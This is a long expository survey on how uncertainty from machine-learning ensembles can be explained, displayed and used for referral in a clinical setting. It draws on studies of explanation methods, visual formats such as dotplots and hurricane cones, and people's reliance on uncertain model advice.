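The example explains total uncertainty. To explain disagreement between models, the program would need to use mutual information as the payoff. Watson and colleagues cover several types of uncertainty and provide statistical procedures to control the error rate of the results. One use they propose is choosing which missing feature to measure next, much as a doctor chooses a test.

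The calculation grows quickly, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. The software also needs a way to work out what a model would predict without a feature's value. If it fills the gap with values from random patients, it can create a record of a newborn with an adult's blood pressure, and the models' predictions for that record may differ for reasons unrelated to the real patient. Antorán and colleagues had argued earlier that methods of this kind are hard to adapt to uncertainty because they can only rate what is already in the input. CLUE can also show that something is missing, such as the stroke that would make an ambiguous digit clear.

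### Which diagnoses the models dispute

With more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor may care more about what the models dispute than about which feature caused the dispute. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give each diagnosis k its own figure:

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

where μ_k is the average of the members' probabilities for the diagnosis and σ_k² is their variance. The formula comes from approximating the entropy near the average prediction by a quadratic curve. The figures add up to roughly the mutual information, in natural units. Suppose five models assess a patient with a headache.

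| Diagnosis | Predictions | Average | Variance | C_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 0.53, 0.53, 0.45, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Tension headache | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.02, 0.02, 0.10, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.026 |

The variance is the same for migraine and tumour, because if one model's probability for migraine is higher than another's, its probability for tumour is lower by the same amount. But dividing the variance by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely diagnoses, so the figure for tumour is 4.5 times that for migraine.

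The approximation can be poor when the models disagree strongly. For patient B, the figures add up to 0.47 bits, but the mutual information is 0.57. In the earlier case where one model disagreed with the other 49, they add up to 0.72 bits, although the mutual information is only 0.14. Ranking patients for referral by these sums would therefore put that patient ahead of B because of a single model.

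Toure and Stephens measure how lopsided the predictions are, and treat the approximation as unreliable when this indicator exceeds 0.3. The indicator is 16 for the lone dissenter but 0 for B, whose predictions are symmetrical, so it misses the approximation's error there. Mutual information can also be split exactly by diagnosis, which Wang and colleagues do as their first step. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximation because the exact share can be very small for a rare diagnosis.

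The researchers tested their figures on nearly 40,000 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. Under one policy, the software referred the patients for whom the model was most uncertain about the two grades that need treatment. They counted how often the model dismissed serious disease in the patients who were not referred. Over the range of referral rates, this risk was 34.7% lower than when the software referred patients by mutual information. Part of the gain must come from singling out the serious grades, since mutual information treats all grades alike. The experiment supports using the figures to decide referrals, but it did not test whether doctors understand them.

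### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it reflects the model's computation, from its plausibility, or how understandable it seems to people. A map that highlights a visible tumour looks plausible but is unfaithful if the models disagree because of a label in the corner of the scan.

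Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations were faithful by blurring the pixels they highlighted, which should reduce the uncertainty if those pixels cause it. They blurred up to 2% or 5% of the pixels in images from four datasets and recorded the largest fall in epistemic uncertainty. Their method reduced uncertainty by 61% on average, compared with 58% for the best alternative and 39% for CLUE. It came first in only one of the eight combinations of dataset and blurring limit, but had the best average because it did fairly well in all of them. CLUE reduced uncertainty by 87% on handwritten digits with up to 5% of the pixels blurred, but by only 35% on photographs of house numbers. Complex images are harder for its autoencoder to reproduce.

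Blurring also creates images unlike those in the training data. Wang and colleagues reported medians for this reason, but the problem is not limited to a few extreme values. A network can become confident about a blurred image without good reason, and this would count as success in the test.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on artificial data, for which they knew the true process. They trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the truth, and drew cases from it to train a Bayesian network. They then checked whether CLUE's proposed changes brought the network's predictions closer to the true outcomes. An improvement indicates that the changes addressed real epistemic uncertainty. Their score combines this improvement with the size of the change and runs from 0 (best) to 1.

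CLUE scored 0.01 on wine quality and 0.26 on digits, the best results for those datasets. A rival method that replaces some features with the values expected from the other features did better on law-school records, with 0.36 against CLUE's 0.52, and on credit records, with 0.45 against 0.52. On the reoffending data, CLUE and both rival methods scored 0.71, which is what the scoring formula would give a method that left every record unchanged. CLUE scored much better for aleatoric uncertainty on the same data, at 0.18, so its explanations of that model are more credible as accounts of noise than of missing knowledge.

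### Faults in the score beneath

A faithful explanation of a flawed uncertainty score reproduces the score's flaws. For example, the simple dropout network described earlier gives a higher variance when it predicts a longer hospital stay, no matter how many long stays were in its training data. A faithful explanation of this variance would highlight whatever makes a stay long, such as a hip fracture, and the doctor would wrongly conclude that the model had too little training data on patients with hip fractures.

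An explanation can also leave out the real cause. In the earlier example of a rare symptom, the ensemble members agreed only because a training penalty had shrunk their weights for that symptom. A gradient map would not highlight the symptom, even though it is the one feature that makes the patient unusual, and the doctor might conclude from this that the models had seen it often.

Toure and Stephens found similar limits when they added errors to the training labels, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. When they trained the whole network with Bayesian methods, the sum of their figures reacted less than mutual information. When they started from a network already trained on other data, both measures got substantially worse. Across their experiments, the quality of the approximate posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. A clinic should therefore check that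 its uncertainty score ranks patients sensibly before it pays for explanations of the score. It could also train a second ensemble and see whether the explanation for patient B stays the same.

### What explanations of uncertainty do for people

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. They recruited 40 graduate students in machine learning, ten for each of four versions of a survey. In each of the 18 questions, participants saw one record the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The records came from the reoffending data and from data on law students' grades. The versions differed only in how the certain record was obtained.

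| Source of the certain record | All answers correct | Correct when the model was certain | Correct when it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by another person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Chosen at random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| One step along the gradient | 53% | 21% | 93% |

CLUE's whole advantage came from the ten questions where the model was certain. Students in the other groups answered "uncertain" to most questions, which was correct for the other eight. CLUE's examples evidently helped people recognize when the model was certain. But the threshold for "uncertain" was based on total uncertainty, which includes noise in the data, so the students may have learned mostly about that noise rather than about epistemic uncertainty.

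A smaller study dealt more directly with epistemic uncertainty. The researchers removed sevens with a dash through the stem and fours with a closed top from a set of handwritten digits, so the network had seen few of either. Five students who saw labelled examples of certain and uncertain digits predicted the network's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time. Five others, who also saw CLUE's corrections, were correct 88% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the study had only ten participants, all trained in machine learning.

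Predicting a model's uncertainty is also different from deciding whether to rely on the model. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied reliance with 208 online participants, who checked eight factual claims with a language model's help. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the certainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted and described how each affected the certainty. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research.

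| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Used it when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Helpfulness of explanation (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Chance could easily have produced the differences in reliance (p = 0.164) and confidence (p = 0.652). Explaining the certainty did not make participants more selective about when to follow the model, but they still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none. Across all groups, participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below.

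The experiment's design may have hidden a benefit. Participants could open the documents with one click, and many judged the claims directly from them. The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. Some explanations were also hard to follow. For a claim about windmills, the explanation treated the match between "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for lower certainty, and one participant described some of the system's output as "very contradictory and confused". The system calculated certainty from the entropy of a single language model's verdict, so the experiment did not test an explanation of why several models disagree.

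The clearest effect was that participants with either kind of explanation were much less likely to open every document. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often seemed to be enough. That saves time when the explanation is right, but a doctor who stops looking at the original scan can no longer notice when the explanation is wrong. If the clinic adds an explanation to B's uncertainty score, it should therefore also record whether doctors still look at the scan.

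## Showing uncertainty in numbers, words and pictures, or referring the case to a person

The clinic also has to decide how B's uncertainty should appear on the doctor's screen. It could use a percentage, a count of similar patients, a word such as "likely", or a picture. It could also send the case to a specialist without showing a figure. Researchers have compared many of these formats, but mostly in tasks about bus arrivals, overnight frost and imaginary sports equipment, so their results are only indirect evidence about how doctors would read a disagreement between models.

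### Percentages, counts, words and colours

People often make mistakes when they have to combine several percentages. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which gynaecologists had to use a mammogram result to work out a patient's chance of having breast cancer. They were told that 1% of women have the disease, mammograms are 90% accurate, and 9% of healthy women test positive. About 79% of the gynaecologists answered incorrectly. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts, 87% answered correctly.

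The calculation is short when it uses counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. In total, about 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer.

The gynaecologists received training as well as a new format, so their improvement doesn't show how much the counts alone helped. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, judge the evidence for using counts instead of percentages to be inconclusive. Counts probably help most when the reader has to do arithmetic, and a doctor reading a single risk has none to do. "Of 100 patients like this, 50 have the disease" would also make patient B sound exactly like patient A. The clinic would have to add that two of its models put B's risk at 5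 in 100 and two at 95 in 100.

A better method of computing the percentage may make little difference to people who see only the percentage. In *Human-Centered Epistemic Uncertainties for Handwritten Digits*, Gentile had 20 people draw digits and then showed them a confidence percentage for each possible digit, computed with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble. Participants' ratings of the predictions and percentages did not differ significantly between the three methods. The sample was small, and the display used averaged predictions, so participants could not see whether the ensemble's members disagreed.

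Colours and words replace the number with a category, which can hide a difference or exaggerate one. Markus and colleagues asked 104 people to answer customers' emails with software that ranked eight prepared replies. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. The groups differed significantly on three of the ten emails, in both directions. For one email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red. Of the people with decimals, 96% chose the right reply, compared with 84% of those with lights. For another, the top two scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. The people with lights did better, by 88% to 66%, perhaps because two equal colours made them judge for themselves.

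The paper is inconsistent about which emails the software got wrong, and no difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. So the experiment doesn't settle which format is better, but it does suggest that a clinic should check how its colour boundaries affect pairs of diagnoses with similar probabilities.

### Intervals

An interval can describe uncertainty about an average or about a single outcome, and readers easily confuse the two. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* with an imaginary game in which the player who slid a boulder farther won 250 "Ice Dollars". The 2,351 participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder won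 only about 57% of the time, and renting it was worth about 18 Ice Dollars to someone who cared only about the average payoff.

Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, based on 1,000 slides per boulder. These intervals extended only about a metre either way, so the boulders looked clearly different. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for a single slide, which extended 30 metres either way and overlapped almost completely. People who saw the confidence intervals were willing to pay more and overestimated the benefit. In a second experiment, drawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals reduced it further.

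The same confusion could arise with the ensemble that predicted a hospital stay of 10 days, with an aleatoric standard deviation of 3 days and an epistemic one of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval is about 6 to 14 days for the average stay of such patients and about 3 to 17 days for this patient's own stay. A ward manager who mistook the first interval for the second would free the bed too early. More training data would make this mistake worse, because the first interval would shrink while stays remained just as variable.

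### Animated draws

Error bars also make it hard to compare two uncertain quantities. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015), Hullman, Resnick and Adar showed 96 people the average amounts of two chemicals in vials of seawater, with bars covering 95% of the vials. They asked how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. The right answer was about 75%, but more than half the viewers underestimated it by about 50 percentage points.

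A hypothetical outcome plot replaces the bars with an animation. Each frame shows one random draw, in this case the two amounts in a single vial, and lasts 0.4 seconds. A viewer can answer the question by counting the frames in which B is higher. Viewers of these plots answered questions about two or three chemicals much more accurately than viewers of error bars or violin plots, which show a distribution as a shape of varying width. For most questions about a single chemical, viewers were about equally accurate with all three displays.

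The animation takes time, and viewers see only a sample. Someone who estimates a 75% probability by counting 20 frames will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The clinic would also have to decide what a frame represents. If each frame showed one simulated patient, the animations for A and B would look the same, with half the patients sick. Showing one model's prediction per frame would reveal epistemic uncertainty, because A's predictions would stay at 0.5 while B's jumped between 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

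### Quantile dotplots

A quantile dotplot draws a distribution as a small number of stacked dots, each with the same probability. With 20 dots, each stands for 5%, so if three dots on a temperature forecast lie below freezing, the reader can count them to get a 15% chance of frost. Kay and colleagues introduced the format in *When(ish) is My Bus?* and found that people's probability estimates varied less with dots than with a smooth curve, by a factor of about 1.15.

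In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested whether reading a forecast better leads to better decisions. Their 408 participants each saw one kind of bus forecast and decided up to 40 times when to leave for the stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come.

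By the end, people with 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 less than in the single-time group. Cumulative plots, which show the chance of still catching the bus at each departure time, worked nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought them hard for the public to read.

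Sentences worked less reliably. Each gave a time and a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive then or later. People with the 60% and 99% versions learned to decide fairly well, but those with the 85% version improved little and ended up close to the group with no uncertainty information. A sentence gives only one point of the distribution, and the point a traveller needs depends on how bad it would be to wait or to miss the bus. Travellers can find that point on a dotplot by counting dots.

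Designers often add the average to such a picture, and readers may then ignore the rest. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested intervals, animated draws, smooth curves and dotplots, each with and without a marked average. Marking the average slightly biased both estimates and decisions, as if people were discounting the uncertainty. In their pilot tests, Fernandes and colleagues found that people performed similarly with and without the most likely arrival time, so the clinic need not worry much about also showing B's average.

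As with animated draws, the clinic would have to plot the models' predictions, with one dot per model, rather than B's possible outcomes. The bus results don't guarantee that doctors would use such a plot well, because the travellers got feedback within seconds, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a patient was sick.

### How a weather ensemble becomes a chance of rain

Weather services have more experience than anyone else of turning ensembles into public information. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US weather service have both run ensembles routinely since 1992. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so forecasters run their simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, and many also vary the simulation itself. To get a chance of rain for a town, they

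1. choose a threshold, such as 0.25 millimetres during the day;
2. count the simulations in which the town gets at least that much;
3. divide by the number of simulations;
4. correct the result using past forecasts and the weather that followed.

If 15 of 50 simulations bring rain to a town, the raw chance of rain is 30%, and the public sees only this average. Each simulation either brings rain or doesn't, so all 0.88 bits of uncertainty would count as epistemic if measured by mutual information.

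Many people misunderstand even that average. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in New York and four European cities what such a forecast means. The correct reading is that rain falls after about 3 in 10 forecasts of this kind. Most New Yorkers chose it, but people in all four European cities rated it the least appropriate option. They preferred to read it as rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area. They probably understood the size of the number but did not know what it was a percentage of, which a forecaster can prevent by writing "on 30 of 100 days like tomorrow". A doctor who reads "50% risk" could also wonder whether half of similar patients are sick or half the models predict disease.

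People can still use probability forecasts to make better decisions. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw the chance of freezing made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature.

### Hurricane cones and tracks

The US National Hurricane Center summarizes a storm's possible paths as a cone on a map. It sets the cone's width from its forecast errors over the previous five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts for later days have larger errors. To someone who doesn't know this, the cone looks like a growing storm with a clear edge.

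Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data*, compared the hurricane forecast cone with a display of separate possible tracks. Participants judged how much damage the storm would do to an oil rig at different places on the map. Those who saw the cone were more likely to believe the storm would grow over time. The separate tracks made this mistake less common, but they led people to expect more damage when the rig lay exactly on a track than when it lay between two, even though the tracks were only a sample of possible paths and another sample would have crossed other points.

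Each display therefore misleads people in a different way. The cone makes a town just outside it look safe, even though the storm's centre leaves the cone about a third of the time and damage extends far from the centre. Tracks show the uncertainty in the path better, but they draw too much attention to individual lines. A doctor could make the same error with B's five predictions if she thought 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 were the only possible risks.

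### AI ensembles in weather forecasting

Weather services now also run ensembles of AI forecasts. ECMWF began running one operationally in July 2025, alongside its physical simulations. It trained its network on past weather with a proper scoring rule and uses random noise to make the ensemble members differ. The US weather agency followed in December 2025, and one of its new systems pools 31 AI forecasts with 31 physical ones. For tropical storms, Google DeepMind's public website shows 50 scenarios up to 15 days ahead, which again raises the choice between showing individual tracks and showing a summary.

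An AI forecast takes far less computation than a physical simulation, so a weather service can run more ensemble members. If members were independent draws, a 30% chance of rain estimated from 50 of them would have a standard error of about 6 points, and one estimated from 1,000 would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. More members do not help if they all use the same network and share its mistakes. Pooling AI and physical forecasts partly solves this, because the two kinds of model are likely to fail in different ways. The public still receives a chance of rain or a map of tracks, and people are no less likely to misread these when they come from an AI model.

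### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one set of words for how probable something is and another for how good the evidence is. Its likelihood terms have fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
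| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and its levels have no numerical definition. Experts place a finding on it by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. The clinic could borrow both scales and write "disease about as likely as not, high confidence" for patient A, and "about as likely as not, low confidence" for patient B. Unlike the single-number formats, this would distinguish the two patients.

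The IPCC's likelihood words seem to work poorly unless their definitions appear in the same sentence. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, tested the words in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less probable than it should be and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

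Padilla and colleagues tested whether people can use a statement of confidence together with a probability. In their first experiment, 90 people decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night from an imaginary budget, and a night below 32°F without blankets cost $6,000, so sending them saved money on average when the chance of frost was above one in six. Each forecast was shown as a 20-dot plot with a standard deviation of 2°F. With that spread, it was best to send blankets when the predicted temperature was below 33.94°F. Participants first saw 12 forecasts without a statement of confidence, then 36 that gave the forecaster's confidence as high, medium or low.

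People took slightly too much risk when forecasts came without a confidence statement. Adding one made them more cautious, and the lower the stated confidence, the more cautious they became. About half of them moved their cut-off by no more than 1°F between no statement and low confidence, while 17 moved it by more than 2°F. Even "high confidence" made people more cautious than no statement, which is odd if the words conveyed only the quality of the forecast. The forecasts without a statement always came first, so practice may explain part of the change.

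The paper describes the choices made under low confidence as more cautious than optimal, but that is true only if the dotplot shows the right spread of errors. A forecaster who doubts a forecast should expect larger errors than the plot shows. At a predicted 34°F, the chance of frost is 16% with a standard deviation of 2°F and 25% with one of 3°F. With the larger standard deviation, sending blankets would be right.

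A second experiment with 90 people varied the spread of the dots as well as the stated confidence. People responded to both, but more to the spread. Their responses to the words also varied widely: depending on the spread, 32% to 41% of participants took more risk when confidence was stated as low than when there was no statement. A clinic that writes "low confidence" beside B's risk therefore can't assume that every doctor will respond in the same direction. It would be safer to also say what the doctor should do, such as order a further test.

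Forecasters could instead widen the distribution to include their doubts and show only the result. This would spare readers from combining two kinds of uncertainty themselves, but Padilla and colleagues warn that it makes the forecast less transparent. This approach would not work for patient B, because the combined probability is still 0.5.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Many experts leave uncertainty out because they fear looking incompetent. Padilla and colleagues cite a survey in which 90 people who make data graphics were reluctant to show uncertainty, partly because they thought it would make their results less credible.

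Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, participants read facts about topics such as unemployment and migration. Some versions gave only a number, some added a numerical range, and some said in words that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This is good evidence against hiding a range to preserve trust. However, the experiments used news statistics, so they do not show how a patient would react to a doctor whose software reports an uncertain result.

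The alpaca experiments fit this result. People trusted forecasts less when the forecaster's stated confidence was lower, but a wider spread of dots hardly affected their trust. They may hear a vague phrase as a judgement on the forecaster's competence, but see a range or a set of dots as part of the forecast. Lower trust can also be appropriate. If the clinic's models are based on little information about patients like B, the doctor ought to trust the models' average less for B than for A.

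### Referring uncertain cases to a person

The clinic can avoid most problems of displaying uncertainty by letting the software handle cases with low uncertainty and referring the rest to a specialist. It then has to choose an uncertainty threshold for referral. Suppose it tests the software on 1,000 patients with known diagnoses and sorts them by the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. For any threshold, coverage is the share of patients not referred, and risk is the share of those patients the software misdiagnoses. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. The table lists five points on the clinic's curve.

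| Keep patients with uncertainty up to | Patients kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bits | 200 | 20% | 2 | 1% |
| 0.15 bits | 400 | 40% | 8 | 2% |
| 0.30 bits | 600 | 60% | 24 | 4% |
| 0.60 bits | 800 | 80% | 60 | 7.5% |
| 1 bit | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% |

If the clinic will accept an error rate of 4%, it should set the threshold at 0.30 bits and refer the other 400 patients. The 4% comes from 24 errors among 600 patients, so its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, and the clinic should check the threshold on new patients before relying on it.

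The clinic could also set the threshold by comparing costs. Suppose an error does ten times as much harm as a specialist's review costs, and specialists make no errors. Referring a group of patients is then worthwhile if the software gets more than 10% of them wrong. It gets 36 of the 200 patients between 0.30 and 0.60 bits wrong (18%), so they should go to a specialist. It gets 16 of the 200 between 0.15 and 0.30 bits wrong (8%), so they should not. The threshold is again 0.30 bits. The clinic pays for 400 reviews and has 24 errors, for a total cost equal to 640 reviews, compared with 1,200 if the software handles every patient and 1,000 if specialists do.

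Specialists also make errors. If they got 10% of the referred patients wrong, reviewing the group with 18% errors would prevent only 16 errors. That would justify 160 reviews, but the group would need 200. The clinic should then refer only the 200 most uncertain patients. A risk-coverage curve shows only the software's errors, so the clinic also has to measure its specialists' error rate on the cases they would receive.

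Patients A and B both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the clinic would refer both, although a specialist reading the same record could help only B. If the clinic ranked patients by epistemic uncertainty instead, it would save the specialist's time on A but leave A's case to software that is wrong half the time. The clinic could use total uncertainty to decide which cases the software should not handle alone, and epistemic uncertainty to decide which of those cases need a specialist and which need a new kind of test.

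Referring uncertain cases to a person has worked in tests that resemble real use. Gentile describes a system by Filos and colleagues (2019) that used Monte Carlo dropout to screen eye photographs for diabetic disease and passed the uncertain ones to human reviewers, which increased diagnostic accuracy.

### When the score misses unfamiliar cases

The clinic's curve holds only for patients like the 1,000 in its test. In *Explainability Through Uncertainty*, Thuy and Benoit (2023) examined what happens to referral when the cases change. They trained networks on data from 2,000 students of an online programming course to predict who would earn a certificate, then applied the networks to other students of the same course, students of the next term's course, and students of a course on ancient Greek heroes at another university. The table shows how often each method was right before any referral.

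| Test students | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| Same course, next term | 64% | 84% | 85% |
| Greek heroes course | 28% | 45% | 31% |

All the methods did very badly on the Greek course, but the ensemble and dropout gave much higher uncertainty estimates than before, while the single network gave lower ones. The single network gave many students an uncertainty of exactly zero, so ranking them by uncertainty could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy on the remaining students stayed at about 28% as more were referred.

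Referral improved the ensemble's accuracy, but the ensemble had to refer 95% of the students to reach 95% accuracy. Dropout reached 80% at the same referral rate. Thuy and Benoit found the best balance between keeping right answers and referring wrong ones when they referred 80% of the students. At that rate, the ensemble kept or referred students correctly 80% of the time, compared with 63% for dropout. An ensemble that refers nearly everyone leaves most of the decisions to people, but the high referral rate at least shows that the model is being used in a setting it doesn't suit.

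The experiment ranked the students within each course and referred a fixed share of them. A clinic that instead fixes its uncertainty threshold in advance runs a greater risk with a single network. Suppose 100 patients of an unfamiliar kind join the original 1,000, and the software gets 72 of them wrong but gives all 100 an uncertainty near zero, so none is referred to a specialist. The software would then keep 700 patients and get 96 of them wrong. Its true risk would be 13.7%, but the curve on file would still show 4%.

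The clinic can't detect this from the uncertainty scores, because the missed cases have low scores. Specialists could instead review a random sample of the patients the software doesn't refer. In a sample of 50, they would expect to find 2 errors if the risk were 4% and about 7 if it were 13.7%. Separately checking how far each record lies from the training data, as in DDU, could catch some of the unfamiliar patients sooner.

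## How people decide when they are shown a model's uncertainty

A clinic can also leave every decision to a doctor and show her the software's prediction and its uncertainty. This helps patients only if she follows the software more readily when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do this, mostly with paid online participants who judged things like incomes, house prices or students' grades. Their conclusions depend partly on how they measure reliance.

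### What the experiments measure

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, but it does not show whether people used the uncertainty. If the software is right 88% of the time, a participant who copies every answer will also be right 88% of the time without looking at the uncertainty.

When the answer is a number, many researchers use the weight of advice. Participants make a first estimate, see the advice, and then revise:

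weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay 6 days, reads that the software predicts 10, and settles on 9. She has moved 3 of the 4 days toward the prediction, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

A high weight is not good in itself. Suppose the doctor and the software both estimate the average stay of patients like this one, with independent and unbiased errors. If her errors have a standard deviation of s and the software's have a standard deviation of t, the best weight for its advice is

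s² / (s² + t²)

When both are 2 days, the best weight is 0.5. If the software's rises to 4 days because its training data included few such patients, the best weight falls to 0.2. The formula leaves out the variation in stays among similar patients because neither she nor the software can predict it. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to discount advice, but aleatoric uncertainty is a reason only if she has information about the patient that the software lacks.

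Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures it on cases where a person's first answer differs from the software's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations the person rejects.

Both figures are based on how decisions turned out. Suppose the software is right in 80% of its disagreements with a doctor who has no other information. She should switch to its answer every time, because no other policy available to her would do better. Her over-reliance would still be 100%.

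### Experiments without a best possible answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments have a more basic fault, which is that even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the best choice from the information provided. Such experiments cannot show that people decide badly. Participants need to know which outcomes are possible, which actions they can choose, how the researchers will score each combination of action and outcome, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome.

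In one example, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and costs $1 if it is delayed. Declining costs $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed, so booking is the better choice whenever the chance of delay is below 36%.

Now suppose the software predicts a delay, and participants know only that it is right for 80% of punctual flights and 80% of delayed ones. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of delay is 80%, and they should not book. If only 10% are delayed, the chance is

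0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%

and they should book despite the warning. A researcher who hasn't told them how common delays are cannot call either choice a mistake.

Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a true answer that participants could not be sure of, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. For 4 studies, the published description did not include enough detail to tell. Many studies also used different standards to judge participants and to pay them, and 14 paid everyone the same amount regardless of performance.

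Hullman and colleagues accept that a comparison between randomly assigned groups is still valid without this information. If people with an uncertainty display are right more often than people without one, the display caused the improvement. But the researcher cannot say that the group without the display was biased, or how much of the available benefit the group with it obtained. Doctors don't know the exact payoffs and base rates either, but they have goals of their own, while participants have to guess what the researcher wants, and different people will guess differently. The criticism therefore weakens claims of over-reliance more than it weakens the differences between groups reported below.

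### Does showing uncertainty help?

In the largest of these experiments to compare predictions with and without uncertainty, showing the uncertainty helped a little. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave each of 445 participants 40 short descriptions of individuals. Depending on the dataset, participants judged whether the person had a high income, was a good credit risk, or would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw only the software's prediction, and others also saw a single figure for its uncertainty. After each answer, everyone learned whether it was right.

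Seeing the prediction alone greatly improved participants' accuracy. Adding the uncertainty improved it further, but this gain was only just significant (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics (9.91 and 2.36), the second gain was about a quarter of the first. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty. They took no longer to answer, so the gain did not come from working more slowly.

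Nearly everyone would still have done better by copying the software, which was right for 76% to 88% of the descriptions in each dataset. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw just the predictions were more accurate than the software, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the uncertainty. This is unsurprising, because participants had the same facts as the software. A doctor who has examined the patient knows more than the record contains, and might gain more from seeing how uncertain a prediction is.

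Marusich and colleagues used an unusual procedure to estimate uncertainty. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each person's record and ran a single random forest on all of them. This measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the record, not how much plausible models disagree. They describe the result as well calibrated because its Brier score, computed from the true answers, was below about 0.25 for right predictions and above it for wrong ones.

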